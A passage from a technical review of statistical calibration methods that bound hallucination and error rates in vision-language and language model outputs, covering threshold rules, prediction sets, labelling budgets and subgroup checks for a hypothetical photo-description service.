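| 10% | 24% | 34% |
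| 20% | 75% | 74% |

With a second look, 34 of every 100 claims pass the filter. If the error rate among them is within the 10% limit, at least 30.6 are correct. Since 79.4 of every 100 claims are correct before filtering, the filter keeps at least 39% of the correct claims, compared with at least 27% without the second look. At the 20% limit, just below the base error rate of 20.6%, the second look brought no gain.

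The guarantee covers only mentions of objects in COCO's 80 categories. A caption that passes could still give the wrong colour, number or position, and the blank-image score is close to chance on most such claims. To extend the guarantee to them, a service would have to include them in its calibration set, and the filter would then probably flag nearly all of them.

### Editing captions with an object detector

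*CEBC* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate object detector in place of the model's own probabilities. The vision-language model first writes a caption, or several from which the system picks the best. The detector then looks for each object the caption mentions. If the detector's confidence in an object is below a threshold, the system changes or removes the mention and keeps as much of the remaining text as it can. Mishra and colleagues report fewer hallucinated objects on COCO and other benchmarks, with caption quality the same or better. This editing needs no retraining and avoids the empty descriptions left when a filter deletes every claim.

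The method sets its threshold at a quantile of the object detector's confidence scores on a small held-out set. Mishra and colleagues describe this as giving explicit control over the risk of hallucination, but the guarantee depends on which objects' scores are used. A 5% quantile of the scores for objects that are really in the pictures limits the share of real objects that the system wrongly removes (a false-alarm rate). A 95% quantile of the scores for absent objects limits the share of invented objects that the system keeps (a missed-hallucination rate). Both guarantees also require exchangeable examples and the small correction for sample size.

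Neither quantile limits the accepted-error rate, because that rate also depends on the base rate, the share of mentions that are invented. To promise that at most 5% of surviving mentions are false, a service using CEBC would have to take a separate set of photographs, label the mentions that survive editing, and apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to those labels.

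## Calibrating answers to questions about images and video

Users of the photo-description service also ask follow-up questions, such as "What is my seat number?" A short answer has no separate claims to remove, so the service must give the answer, abstain, or offer several candidates.

### COIN

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) limits the accepted-error rate, which here is the share of given answers that are wrong, and aims to guarantee that limit with high confidence. FactTest instead limits the share of wrong answers that are accepted.

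The method has three steps.

1. Run the model on questions with known answers, score each answer and mark it right or wrong. The usual score is entropy, over the options or over the meanings of repeated answers.
2. At each possible threshold τ, count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and compute a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate. The looser Hoeffding bound also works.
3. Lower τ from the top for as long as the bound stays at or below α.

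The paper argues that the third step makes a correction for repeated tests unnecessary. That would be true if the thresholds were tested in a fixed order from a sensible starting point, but the published formula starts at the strictest threshold. Only one calibration answer meets that threshold, and even if that answer is right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 95%. Followed literally, the procedure therefore stops before it accepts any answers. Another passage describes choosing the loosest threshold that passes the test. That is the uncorrected scan, which exceeded its limit too often in Xu and colleagues' tests on image claims. A service can fix the procedure by choosing the starting threshold on its tuning set.

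COIN's results point to the same problem. The paper measures the share of correct answers that the method accepts, but counts it as zero for any random split where the test error exceeds the limit. With the text model Vicuna-13B and a 25% limit, the Hoeffding version scored 92% on this measure and the Clopper-Pearson version scored 79%. The Hoeffding bound is never lower than the Clopper-Pearson bound, so the Hoeffding version cannot accept more answers from the same data. If both versions used the same 100 splits, the Clopper-Pearson version must have exceeded the limit in at least 13 of them, although δ was 5%. Chance variation in the test questions may explain some of these failures.

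COIN still kept many more right answers than conformal alignment, an earlier method that compares every new answer with the whole calibration set. On text-only commonsense questions, with Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% limit on the error rate, COIN accepted 85% of the right answers, compared with 49% for conformal alignment. The image test used five vision-language models and MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about pictures, and the paper reports that the error rate stayed within the limit there too.

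### Rules that answer more questions

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, give up the high-confidence guarantee in order to answer more questions. LEC stands for "linear expectation constraints". The method uses the lowest τ that satisfies

number of accepted errors + 1 ≤ α × number of accepted answers.

In the earlier example of ten thresholds with a 5% limit, the Bonferroni correction let the service accept 300 claims and testing in a fixed order let it accept 400. LEC's rule would let it accept 500 claims with 22 errors, because 23 is less than 25.

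The paper compared LEC with a Clopper-Pearson scan on TriviaQA, a set of text questions, using eight models. At a 5% limit, neither method accepted any answers from one model. For the other seven, LEC accepted 0.6 to 9.8 percentage points more of the right answers than the scan did. With Qwen2.5-14B, LEC accepted 72% of them and the scan accepted 62%.

A simple case contradicts LEC's theorem, which states that the accepted-error rate, averaged over calibration sets, is at most α. Suppose 11% of answers are wrong, the limit is 10% and the scores are random numbers. Every threshold then has a true error rate of 11%, so the only way to respect the limit is to answer nothing. But LEC's rule accepts answers whenever the ten highest-scoring calibration answers happen to be right, since 0 + 1 ≤ 0.1 × 10. This alone happens in 31% of calibration sets. The proof wrongly treats the new answer as interchangeable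 with the calibration answers, although only the calibration answers were used to set τ.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, point out that the loss behind LEC's rule is not monotone, so the standard proof for conformal risk control does not apply to it. Their own rule uses nearly the same condition but requires every higher threshold to satisfy it too. They claim only that the error rate settles at or below α as the calibration set grows, an asymptotic guarantee that does not apply to a set of any particular size.

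They tested the rules on two text models and two sets of text questions, with a 15% limit and 100 random splits. The table shows averages over the four combinations of model and question set.

| Rule | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Splits above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error at the limit | 61% | 16.5% | 66% |
| LEC | 56% | 14.7% | 22% |
| Asymptotic rule | 52% | 14.1% | 10% |
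| Clopper-Pearson scan | 45% | 12.1% | 2% |

On these figures, the two less conservative rules answered 7 to 11 percentage points more questions than the Clopper-Pearson scan. The order of the rows is plausible, but the sizes of the gaps are doubtful. With about 500 accepted calibration answers, LEC's rule allows only one fewer error than the uncorrected rule in the first row, too small a change to cut the failures from 66% to 22%. Like COIN, the asymptotic rule starts at its highest threshold, which accepts nothing and already fails the test, so the experiments must have used a different rule from the published one.

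Lin and Dong used no images, but the LEC paper tested two LLaVA models and two InternVL2 models on 2,017 illustrated school science questions from ScienceQA and 517 open-ended questions from MM-Vet v2. It reports that average error rates stayed within the limit and that LEC kept more correct answers than the Clopper-Pearson scan, though it gives exact figures only for its text experiments.

For open questions, the results also depend on how answers are labelled. By default, the LEC researchers counted an answer as right if a program scored its sentence similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher. "Your seat is 14A" and "Your seat is 14B" are very similar sentences, so a service that labelled answers this way could meet its error limit and still misread seat numbers.

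Switching to a better score can increase the number of accepted answers more than switching to a less cautious rule. On TriviaQA, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2% limit, LEC accepted 76% of the right answers when semantic entropy used five sampled answers and 89% when it used twenty. With a different agreement score, which measures degrees of similarity between answers, LEC accepted 94% using five samples.

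LEC can also pass difficult questions to a second model. The system accepts the first model's answer if its score is high enough, otherwise tries the second model, and abstains if both scores are too low. At a 5% error limit on text questions, Qwen2.5-3B alone answered 20.3%, and the pair of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B answered 33.9%. Llama alone answered 33.4%, so the main benefit of the pair was that the smaller model supplied about half of the answers. The two thresholds need to be calibrated together. When the researchers calibrated each model separately, the pair exceeded the limit, probably because the second model receives only the questions that the first found difficult.

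### Sets of candidate answers

The service could show every answer that remains plausible instead of abstaining. For multiple-choice questions, split conformal prediction builds a set of options that includes the right one with a chosen probability. It scores each option, then sets τ by applying the rule that limits false alarms to only the scores of the right options in the calibration set. The answer set contains every option that scores at least τ.

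Suppose a user asks what colour the sofa is, and the options are grey, blue, black and green. Each option's score is the share of 36 sampled answers that chose it. In nine calibration questions, the right options scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. With α = 0.2, τ is the second-lowest score, 0.30, and the set leaves out the right option 20% of the time. With α = 0.1, τ is the lowest score, 0.10.

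| Option | Sampled answers | Score | Set with α = 0.2 | Set with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 18 | 0.50 | Included | Included |
| Blue | 13 | 0.36 | Included | Included |
| Black | 4 | 0.11 | Left out | Included |
| Green | 1 | 0.03 | Left out | Left out |

If the answers had split evenly, each option would have scored 0.25 and the set with α = 0.2 would be empty. The service would then have to abstain or show all four options.

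Ye and Wei (2025), in *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested this method on ScienceQA and on MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with images. They used eight models from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 families. For each question, they sampled 36 answers and used a small text model to match them to the options. With α = 0.2 and half of the data used for calibration, the sets missed the right option in 19.1% to 19.6% of ScienceQA questions and 16.3% to 18.4% of MMMU questions, depending on the model.

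Ye and Wei discarded any question for which none of the 36 answers was right, so these results leave out the hardest questions. A live service couldn't discard them because it doesn't know the right answers, so its sets would miss the right answer more often. The paper also presents raising α, which makes the sets smaller, as a way to filter out hallucinations, but this removes right options as well as wrong ones. One passage reverses the meaning of α and describes low values as more permissive.

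### TRON: sets for open questions

An open question has no fixed list of options, so the system must generate the candidate answers itself. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) calibrates one rule for when to stop sampling answers and another for which answers to reject, and tests them on tasks that include writing radiology reports. *Sample then Identify* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRON, a version that needs only the text of the answers, so it works with closed models. TRON has two steps, each with its own limit on the error rate.

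TRON first sets the number of answers to sample. For each calibration question, it counts how many samples it takes to get a right answer. With 99 questions and a limit of α = 0.1, it uses the 90th-smallest count. If that count is 12, TRON samples 12 answers to every new question, and they include a right one with probability at least 90%.

In the second step, TRON decides which answers to keep. It groups the sampled answers by meaning, scores each group by its share of the samples, and keeps the groups that score at least τ. It sets τ so that, when the samples include a right answer, the probability of dropping that answer's group is at most β. Suppose τ is 0.2 and a user asks what instrument a woman in a video is playing. If seven answers are cello, three are violin and two are double bass, TRON keeps cello (0.58) and violin (0.25) but drops double bass (0.17). The calibration questions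 need 12 samples each in this step too, so that their shares are comparable with those of new questions.

The final set fails if the first step fails, or if the first succeeds and the second fails. The overall limit is therefore

α + (1 − α)β = α + β − αβ,

which is 19% when both limits are 10%.

The experiments used two collections of multiple-choice questions about videos, Video-MME and NExT-QA, and two with open-ended questions, MUSIC-AVQA and MSVD. The eight models were NExT-GPT, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, and two versions each of VideoLLaMA and PandaGPT. With the 19% limit on Video-MME, the answer sets for the four VideoLLaMA and PandaGPT models missed the right answer 17.7% to 18.1% of the time. Using a score that also gave an answer credit for similar answers reduced these rates to between 16.7% and 17.7% and made the sets slightly smaller. Video-MME has 2,700 questions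 about 900 videos. If the random split put questions about the same video in both halves, error rates may be higher on new videos.

Sampling more answers does not help with a question that the model always gets wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that sampled sets can reach a coverage target only if right answers appear for at least that share of calibration questions. If a model never samples a right answer for 15% of them, TRON cannot meet a 10% limit in its first step. TRON's published description avoids this problem by assuming that every calibration question has a right answer among its samples.

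### What a guarantee on sets promises

A guarantee that the set contains a right answer 90% of the time is much weaker than a guarantee that 90% of the displayed answers are right. If 100 sets contain three options each and 90 of those sets include the right one, the user sees 300 options, of which 90, or 30%, are right. On Video-MME, VideoLLaMA-7B's sets held 2.81 options on average and included the right one 82% of the time, so about 29% of the displayed options were right.

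A 90% coverage target does not guarantee 90% accuracy even when a set contains a single answer. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested text models with this target, and coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of it. But when a Qwen model's set contained only one option, that option was right 84% to 87% of the time in English and 71% to 78% in Arabic. Sets that contained every option raised the overall coverage because they always included the right one. With temperature-scaled or otherwise rescaled probabilities, 25% of the English questions and 40% of the Arabic ones received such a set.

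A service could show an answer when the set contains only one and abstain otherwise. It would fix this rule, then collect new labelled questions and apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to the error rate among the answers shown.

### Set size as a warning of hallucination

A large prediction set can warn of a hallucination when the model's answers vary because it is guessing. Set size is most useful for comparing questions put to the same model, with the same α and after merging answers that mean the same thing. The TRON paper found that without this merging, average set size was an unstable guide to which model was more uncertain.

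Set size is less reliable for comparing models. On MSVD, PandaGPT-13B and GPT-4o mini were almost equally accurate, at 86.0% and 85.7%, but their sets averaged 2.21 and 1.21 answers. PandaGPT-7B had the lowest accuracy of the eight models, 77.3%, and some of the smallest sets, averaging 1.12 answers.

A small set also doesn't prove that an answer is right. If a model misreads a seat number the same way every time, the set contains only that wrong answer. The service should therefore measure accuracy for each set size before it treats small sets as safe.

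### Audio

Little published work appears to guarantee an error rate for answers about sound. The TRON experiments come closest, because the models received each video's soundtrack as well as its images. On Video-MME, the researchers silenced increasing shares of the soundtrack for VideoLLaMA-7B and PandaGPT-7B. They report that sound improved accuracy somewhat and made the models more confident, as measured by set size.

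*Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, 2026) compared uncertainty measures on four open models and five sets of questions about audio recordings. Removing the audio lowered the AUROC for detecting wrong answers by 0.101 on average, while removing the question lowered it by only 0.010. The scores therefore depend on the recording, and the blank-photograph test checks whether image scores depend on the image in the same way. A service could use these audio scores with any of the threshold rules above, but it would need labelled recordings from its own users to know its error rate.

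## How many labelled examples are needed

Every threshold rule needs a minimum number of labelled examples. With fewer, the detector has to flag every claim to meet a limit on missed hallucinations, and flag none to meet a limit on false alarms. The table gives the minimums. Rows that count accepted claims, or responses under a Hoeffding bound, assume the best case, in which labelling finds no errors.

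| Guarantee | What to count | Formula | 10% limit | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Hallucinated claims, correct claims or responses | 1/α − 1 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| High confidence, one threshold, δ = 0.05 | The same, or accepted claims | ln δ / ln(1 − α) | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| High confidence, ten thresholds with Bonferroni correction, δ = 0.05 | Accepted claims | ln(δ/10) / ln(1 − α) | 51 | 104 | 528 |
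| Hoeffding bound, one threshold, δ = 0.1 | Responses | ln(1/δ) / (2α²) | 116 | 461 | 11,513 |
| Hoeffding bound, 20,000 thresholds, δ = 0.1 | Responses | ln(20,000/δ) / (2α²) | 611 | 2,442 | 61,031 |

The first row follows from the condition α ≥ 1/(n + 1), which Li and colleagues' theorem for ConfLVLM requires. Tong and colleagues give the formula in the second row. It follows from requiring (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, where (1 − α)ⁿ is the probability that even the highest of n hallucinated scores is too low a threshold.

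The last row describes IntroConformal, which had 400 responses, too few to guarantee a 10% error rate. Its minimum is slightly higher than 611, because a larger calibration set supplies more thresholds to test, and testing more thresholds requires more responses. With 50 claims per response, the minimum is 634 responses.

### Minimum and useful sizes

A service with only the minimum number of hallucinated examples has to set τ to the highest score among them. One correct claim mislabelled as hallucinated can then raise τ so far that the detector flags nearly every claim.

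More examples allow a lower threshold, which flags fewer correct claims. Suppose the scores of correct and hallucinated claims in the running example follow two bell curves of equal width, and the service wants 95% confidence that it misses at most 5% of hallucinations. It would flag about 65% of correct claims with 59 hallucinated examples, 53% with 200 and 45% with 1,000. If it knew the score distribution exactly, it would still flag 40%.

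The gap between minimum and useful sample sizes is wider for a limit on errors among accepted claims. If 3% of accepted claims are wrong, a sample of 59 contains no errors only 17% of the time, so the service would usually fail to certify a 5% limit that it meets. For an 80% chance of certifying it, the service needs to label about 630 accepted claims. It doesn't have to label flagged claims if it has already fixed τ.

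Some losses remain however many labels the service collects. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs*, shows that if a share μ of answers is wrong and μ is above α, any valid filter must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. With 20% of claims hallucinated and a 5% limit on the accepted-error rate, this is 15.8%, and only a perfect detector could flag so few. A pilot sample that estimates μ can therefore show whether a limit is realistic before the service pays for a full calibration set.

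### Variation around the target

The average guarantee has the lowest minimum because it allows the result to vary from one calibration set to the next. If τ is the k-th lowest of n scores, the Beta distribution of the true error rate has parameters n + 1 − k and k. Its mean is p = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is

√( p(1 − p) / (n + 2) ).

For a 10% target, this gives the following spread.

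| Calibration examples | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of true error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.1 points | 4.0% to 17.4% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.5% to 15.2% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 6.7% to 13.6% |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 7.6% to 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 8.5% to 11.6% |

Halving the spread takes about four times as many examples. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) uses simulations to compare calibration sets of 100 and 1,000 examples, and concludes that with 100 the average guarantee poorly predicts what a single calibrated model will achieve.

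Li and colleagues tested this for ConfLVLM with Llama-3.2-Vision, using calibration sets of 50 to 400 images and 50 random splits at each size. At every size, the filter met its target on average and removed the same share of claims, but the results varied less with larger sets. The Beta distribution predicts this pattern. But with 50 examples, about one calibration in twenty gives a true error rate above 17%.

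Atabuzzaman and colleagues also varied the calibration set from 50 to 400 examples and got a different result. As the set grew, IntroConformal's error rate rose towards the target from below, and the share of empty descriptions fell sharply between 100 and 200 examples before levelling off. The Hoeffding margin explains the sharp fall. At δ = 0.1 it is 15.2 percentage points with 50 responses and 10.7 with 100, so no threshold could pass a 10% test at those sizes, even with no observed errors. With 200 responses the margin is 7.6 points, so a threshold can pass with an observed error of up to 2.4%. A small calibration set therefore makes IntroConformal return empty descriptions, rather than making its error rate unpredictable as it does for ConfLVLM.

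### Rare errors, repeated photographs and groups

Limiting the rate of missed hallucinations takes more labelling when the model hallucinates less, because only hallucinated claims count towards the minimum of 59. If a share π of claims is hallucinated, finding 59 of them takes about 59/π labels.

| Share of claims hallucinated | Labels for 59 hallucinated claims | Labels for 299 hallucinated claims |
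|---|---|---|
| 20% | 295 | 1,495 |
| 5% | 1,180 | 5,980 |
| 1% | 5,900 | 29,900 |

These figures are averages, so at a 5% error rate, a service that wants to be 95% sure of finding 59 wrong claims should plan for more than 1,400 labels. The 5% row is realistic, since about 5% of GPT-4o-mini's claims were wrong in the ConfLVLM tests. By contrast, a limit on the accepted-error rate is easier to certify when the model is better, because it counts all accepted claims, both right and wrong.

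Labelling one claim per photograph would require 1,180 photographs for 1,180 labels. The service could instead label every claim in each description, then draw one hallucinated claim at random from each description that has any. If each description has ten claims and 5% of claims are hallucinated, independently of one another, 40% of descriptions contain at least one hallucination. About 150 photographs would then supply 59 hallucinated claims, each from a different photograph. This takes about 1,500 labels, but labellers study only an eighth as many photographs. The guarantee would cover a random hallucination from a random faulty description. If hallucinations cluster in a few descriptions, more photographs would be needed.

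If the service wants a separate threshold for each of five kinds of photograph, such as documents, food and street scenes, it needs 59 hallucinated claims for each kind. That takes about 5,900 labels in total if 5% of claims are hallucinated. For 95% confidence that all five limits hold at once, the service can use δ = 0.01 for each kind, which raises the minimum to 90 hallucinated claims per kind and the total to about 9,000 labels. If one kind makes up only 2% of photographs, random sampling would take about 90,000 labels to find 90 hallucinated claims about that kind of photograph. Sampling each kind separately avoids this and keeps the guarantee, since each threshold uses only data from its own kind.

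### Labelling fewer claims

A service can often determine the threshold without collecting every label. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this when calibrating how many top-ranked candidates a system should return so that they include an acceptable one. The method checks the first candidate for every calibration question, then the second candidate for questions that still lack an acceptable one, and so on, until no remaining label could change the threshold. It needed 33% fewer checks on a document search task, and 74% to 82% fewer on maths problems, than finishing one question at a time under the same stopping rule. The threshold is the same as with complete labelling, so the guarantee is unchanged. The method suits the first step of TRON, which counts how many samples each question needs before a right answer appears.

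The same reasoning could make most of ConfLVLM's labels unnecessary. With 400 descriptions, α = 0.1 and zero tolerance, τ is the 361st smallest calibration value, or the 40th largest. Each value is the score of the highest-scoring error in one description. Labellers can start with the highest-scoring claims across all descriptions and work down, skipping the rest of a description once they find an error in it. When they find an error in a 40th description, that error's score is τ. For LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP scores, the filter removed about 90% of claims, so labellers would check at most about 950 of the 9,500. Shuffling the claims in batches would stop labellers from guessing the scores.

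Testing thresholds in a fixed order also lowers the minimum number of labelled examples without losing the high-confidence guarantee, because it needs no Bonferroni correction. With ten thresholds, a 5% limit needs 59 accepted claims instead of 104. A Hoeffding test at 10% needs 116 responses instead of 611.

The starting point still matters. Kotte scanned 200 evenly spaced thresholds from the top on text tasks, starting with the first that accepted at least 20 answers. At δ = 0.1, a 10% limit needs more than that with any of the three bounds Kotte compared, even if every accepted answer is right:

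- The Hoeffding bound needs 150 answers.
- The empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter when losses vary little, needs 71.
- A betting bound needs at least 49. It treats each correct answer as a won bet against the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and certifies the threshold when the winnings are large enough.

Of 716 configurations at strict limits, the three bounds certified 51, 72 and 80 respectively. For answers that are either right or wrong, the Clopper-Pearson bound would need only 22 labelled examples. The betting bound is more useful for fractional losses, such as the share of a description's claims that are wrong.

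Active labelling labels informative examples more often. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) describes a system that decides at random whether to label each new example, with a probability that depends on the example. It then divides the loss on each labelled example by that probability, so a labelled hallucination that had a 20% chance of being labelled counts as five. The guarantee holds for finite samples and at every moment, so a service can stop labelling whenever τ is good enough. The labelling probability must have a lower limit above zero. The loss must also never rise with the threshold, so the method can limit accepted hallucinations as a share of all claims, but not as a share of accepted claims.

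The guarantee from ordinary calibration does not hold if a service keeps adding labels until the result looks good. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) provides a guarantee for calibration sets that grow over time. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold in the sequence meets the chosen error limit, so the service can label in batches.

Other active methods estimate an error rate without certifying a limit. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a smaller model to decide where labels would reduce uncertainty most. On a set of general-knowledge questions, 144 labels chosen this way gave as accurate an estimate as 200 chosen at random, and the method also helped on vision-language benchmarks. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that choosing adaptively which confidence levels to check makes the estimation error shrink with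 the square root of the number of labels, rather than the cube root, as with passive checking. These methods suit the tuning set, where the service compares detectors and needs no guarantee.

### Adding model labels or other data

Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct a judge's labels in a different way from Feng and colleagues. They estimate the error rate as

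judge's error rate on N claims + average of (human label − judge label) on n claims,

where a label is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The variance of this estimate is

σ²_judge / N + σ²_difference / n,

compared with σ²_human / n for human labels alone. The method helps when the judge and the humans rarely disagree.

In the earlier example, where both people and a judge labelled 500 accepted claims, the variance of the human labels is 0.038 and the variance of the differences is 0.014. Adding 10,000 more claims labelled only by the judge makes the estimate as precise as one from about 1,190 human labels. If the judge had wrongly flagged 24 correct claims instead of 5, the variance of the differences would have been 0.050, and the 500 human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate.

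Einbinder and colleagues turn this estimate into a threshold rule with a finite-sample, high-confidence guarantee. The guarantee holds however bad the judge is, but it requires correct human labels and unlabelled claims from the same source as the labelled ones. Finite-sample bounds tend to be cautious, so the real saving is likely to be smaller than an estimate based on the variances. They tested the rule on image classification and on deciding when a language model can stop reading a text early.

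A service may also have many labelled claims that are synthetic or come from an older model. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) pools such data with a small set of real claims from the current model, and limits how much the miss rate can rise if the two sets differ. Suppose the service has only 15 real hallucinated claims, aims to miss 5% on average and will tolerate 7% at worst. It computes two thresholds from the real claims, at 5% and 7%, and a third from the pooled claims at 5%. It uses the pooled threshold if this lies between the other two, and otherwise uses whichever of those two is nearer to it.

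With 15 real examples, the 5% rule alone would flag everything, because it needs 19. The 7% rule needs only 14, so it gives a usable lower end for the range. The average miss rate is guaranteed not to exceed 7%, whatever the quality of the borrowed data, and it approaches 5% if the borrowed claims resemble the real ones. In one test on predicted protein structures, with a 5% target and a 10% worst case, the system rejected every part of a protein when it used only the real data. The combined method rejected 85.6%, with an error of about 7% on the rest. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025), an earlier method, addresses the same shortage where each group or class has only a few examples.

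### CLOSE and thresholds without labels

*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, November 2026) sets a threshold without labelled claims. When the model first names an object in a caption, the system computes the probability that the model would answer Yes if asked whether the object is in the image. It combines this with a score from hidden states, then ranks the object's risk against objects from earlier images. If the object falls in the riskiest share q, the system goes back and makes the model write something else. The ranking needs only 100 to 200 unlabelled images to start. The method needs access to the model's internals during generation, so customers of a closed model cannot use it.

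With q set at 20%, the share of named objects that were not in the COCO photographs fell from 25.5% to 12.9% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 20.5% to 5.4% for Qwen3-VL. These figures are calculated from the published counts and exclude the errors that Wang and Lai attribute to the word-matching script. Each model also lost about 4% of the real objects it had named.

The same setting left LLaVA-1.5 with more than twice the error rate of Qwen3-VL because q controls how often the system refuses an object. If old and new objects are exchangeable, the refusal rate is within 1/(n + 1) of q, where n is the number of objects in memory. In 18 test runs, it stayed within 3.3 percentage points of q. Wang and Lai state that controlling the refusal rate does not control the error rate. They also used labels from 1,160 annotated images during development to help choose which layers of each model to read.

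A service could still use CLOSE to improve its captions and then, as with CEBC, certify the result on labelled mentions from new photographs. It would first have to fix q and stop updating the system. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence would take at least 59 labels if none of the mentions were wrong, 93 if one were wrong and 124 if two were.

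## Checking the guarantee on subgroups and after deployment

A threshold's guarantee is proven only for new claims that come from the same source and pass through the same pipeline as the calibration claims. A software mistake, a biased sample or a later change can break that condition without visible signs. The photo-description service therefore has to measure its error rate before launch and keep measuring it afterwards.

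### The acceptance test

For the acceptance test, the service freezes the model, the prompts, the detector and τ. It runs the system on 1,000 photographs not used for tuning or calibration, and people label one random claim from each without seeing its score. Suppose they find 200 hallucinated claims and 800 correct ones.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims accepted | 13 of 200 (6.5%) | 3.5% to 11% |
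| Correct claims accepted | 476 of 800 (59.5%) | 56% to 63% |
| Descriptions with every claim flagged | 300 of 5,000 (6%) | 5.4% to 6.7% |

The last row needs no labels, so the service can measure it on many more photographs. If the test fails and the staff adjust τ until it passes on the same claims, those claims have become tuning data and the service needs a new test set.

The service's target was to miss at most 5% of hallucinations, but it missed 6.5% in the test. Whether this points to a fault depends on how the service set τ. With the average guarantee, τ is the 191st of the 200 hallucinated calibration scores. Random variation in the calibration sample gives the true miss rate a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and random variation in the test sample has a similar effect on the measured rate. The combined standard deviation is 2.2 points.

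If nothing is wrong, the rank argument applies to all 400 calibration and test scores together and gives the exact chance of each test result.

| Test hallucinations accepted | Chance if τ is the 191st score (average guarantee) | Chance if τ is the 196th score (high confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or more (6.5%) | 26% | 2% |
| 16 or more (8%) | 11% | 0.5% |
| 19 or more (9.5%) | 4% | 0.1% |
| 23 or more (11.5%) | 0.8% | under 0.1% |

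A result of 13 is ordinary under the average guarantee but already suspicious under the high-confidence rule. Under the average guarantee, the staff should start looking for a fault at around 19. An ordinary result doesn't certify the threshold, because the interval extends to 11%. The staff should also check a surprisingly good result, because a lenient judge that labelled both sets would produce one.

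### A 5% rate that hides 20%

Suppose another test finds exactly the 5% the service wanted, and the staff then split the hallucinated claims by type.

| Type of claim | Hallucinated | Accepted | Missed-hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts ("three people") | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Everything else | 160 | 2 | 1.3% |
| All | 200 | 10 | 5% |

A user who asks how many steps lead down to a platform faces four times the service's advertised error rate. The guarantee covers only the average over all hallucinated claims, so the proof still holds. Such a gap is plausible because some detector scores are close to chance on counts. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* likewise warns that when its own method is calibrated on a mix of tasks or users, the result for any one of them may be far from the target.

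Forty claims are enough to show the problem here, because the 95% interval for the counting claims is 9% to 36%. But a service that checks 20 groups at the 5% level should expect about one false warning. To limit false warnings, it can choose the groups in advance and divide the 5% among them.

### One threshold per group

The direct remedy is to set a separate τ for counting claims, using only hallucinated counting claims. If scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width and the shared threshold keeps 60% of correct claims in both groups, separate 5% thresholds would keep only 29% of correct counting claims but 80% of the others, which the shared threshold flagged more often than necessary.

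The service must be able to identify a claim's group from the claim or the photograph, without knowing whether the claim is true. Groups can overlap, as when a counting claim concerns a blurred photograph. If the guarantee limits missed hallucinations, the service can apply the higher of the two groups' thresholds, which cannot increase the number of hallucinations accepted in either group. With many overlapping groups, this flags far more claims than necessary.

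Multicalibration deals with overlapping groups by correcting the scores. It requires

P(claim is correct | score = s, claim is in group G) ≈ s

for every score s and every group G in a chosen list. A standard procedure looks for a group and a range of scores where the average score differs from the share of correct claims, shifts those scores by the difference, and repeats until no large gap remains. If only 70% of counting claims that score 0.9 are correct, their scores fall to 0.7. With perfectly multicalibrated scores, accepting only claims above 0.95 would keep the accepted-error rate below 5% in every group. It would not equalise the missed-hallucination rates, which also depend on how many hallucinations in each group score highly.

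### Thresholds that depend on the input

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, let the threshold vary with features of the prompt and response. They start, as ConfLVLM does, from the lowest threshold S at which each calibration response is acceptable. They then fit a function g of the features that predicts a high quantile of S, by minimising a penalty that for each response is

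(1 − α)(S − g) if S is above g, and α(g − S) otherwise.

With α = 0.1, the loss penalizes predicting too low nine times as heavily as predicting too high by the same amount, so the best fit lies above about 90% of the values. The fit should also include the new response, but its S is unknown. The method therefore considers every possible value of S, refits g for each one, and takes as τ the largest value that is no greater than the refitted g's prediction for that response. Including the new response serves the same purpose as the "+ 1" in split calibration.

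If the features only indicate which groups a response belongs to, the response error rate is at most α in every group, including overlapping ones. A slightly randomised version of the method makes the rate exactly α. The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets.

The researchers tested this on short biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of people with Wikipedia pages, allowing up to three false claims in each. They grouped the people by page views. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with popularity. The group-based thresholds held it close to the target in every group by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

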